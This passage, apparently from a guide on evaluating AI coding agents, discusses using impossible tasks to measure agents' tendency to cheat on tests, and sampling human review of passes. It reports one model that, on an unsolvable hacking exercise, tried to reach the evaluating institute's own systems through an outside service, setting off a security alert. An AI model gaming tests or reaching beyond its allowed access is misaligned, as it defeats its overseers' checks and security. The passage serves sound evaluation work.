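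Results are easiest to interpret on tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly, because every pass counts as a violation. But these tasks have to be truly impossible. Zhong and colleagues discarded 8.8% of their SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, because the original solution or an empty patch could pass them. They did not check the puzzles this way because the puzzles had no standard solutions. These tasks also measure only an agent's tendency to cheat, not how well it does honest work.

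Impossible tasks can also be dangerous. The institute once misconfigured a hacking exercise, which made it impossible to solve. One model responded by trying to reach the institute's own evaluation systems through an outside service, which set off a security alert. Anyone who sets impossible tasks on purpose should therefore isolate the agent first.

For most buyers, the cheapest sound procedure is to run automatic tests on everything and have people grade a random sample of the passes, using the record of the agent's work. Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 tasks, and reviewers find 50 of 100 randomly chosen passes acceptable. The acceptable share of all passes is then probably between 40% and 60%, so the agent passed and did acceptable work on roughly 240 to 360 tasks. Grading 400 passes instead of 100 would halve the uncertainty at four times the cost. Reviewers should also grade some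 of the failures, in case the tests are rejecting good work.
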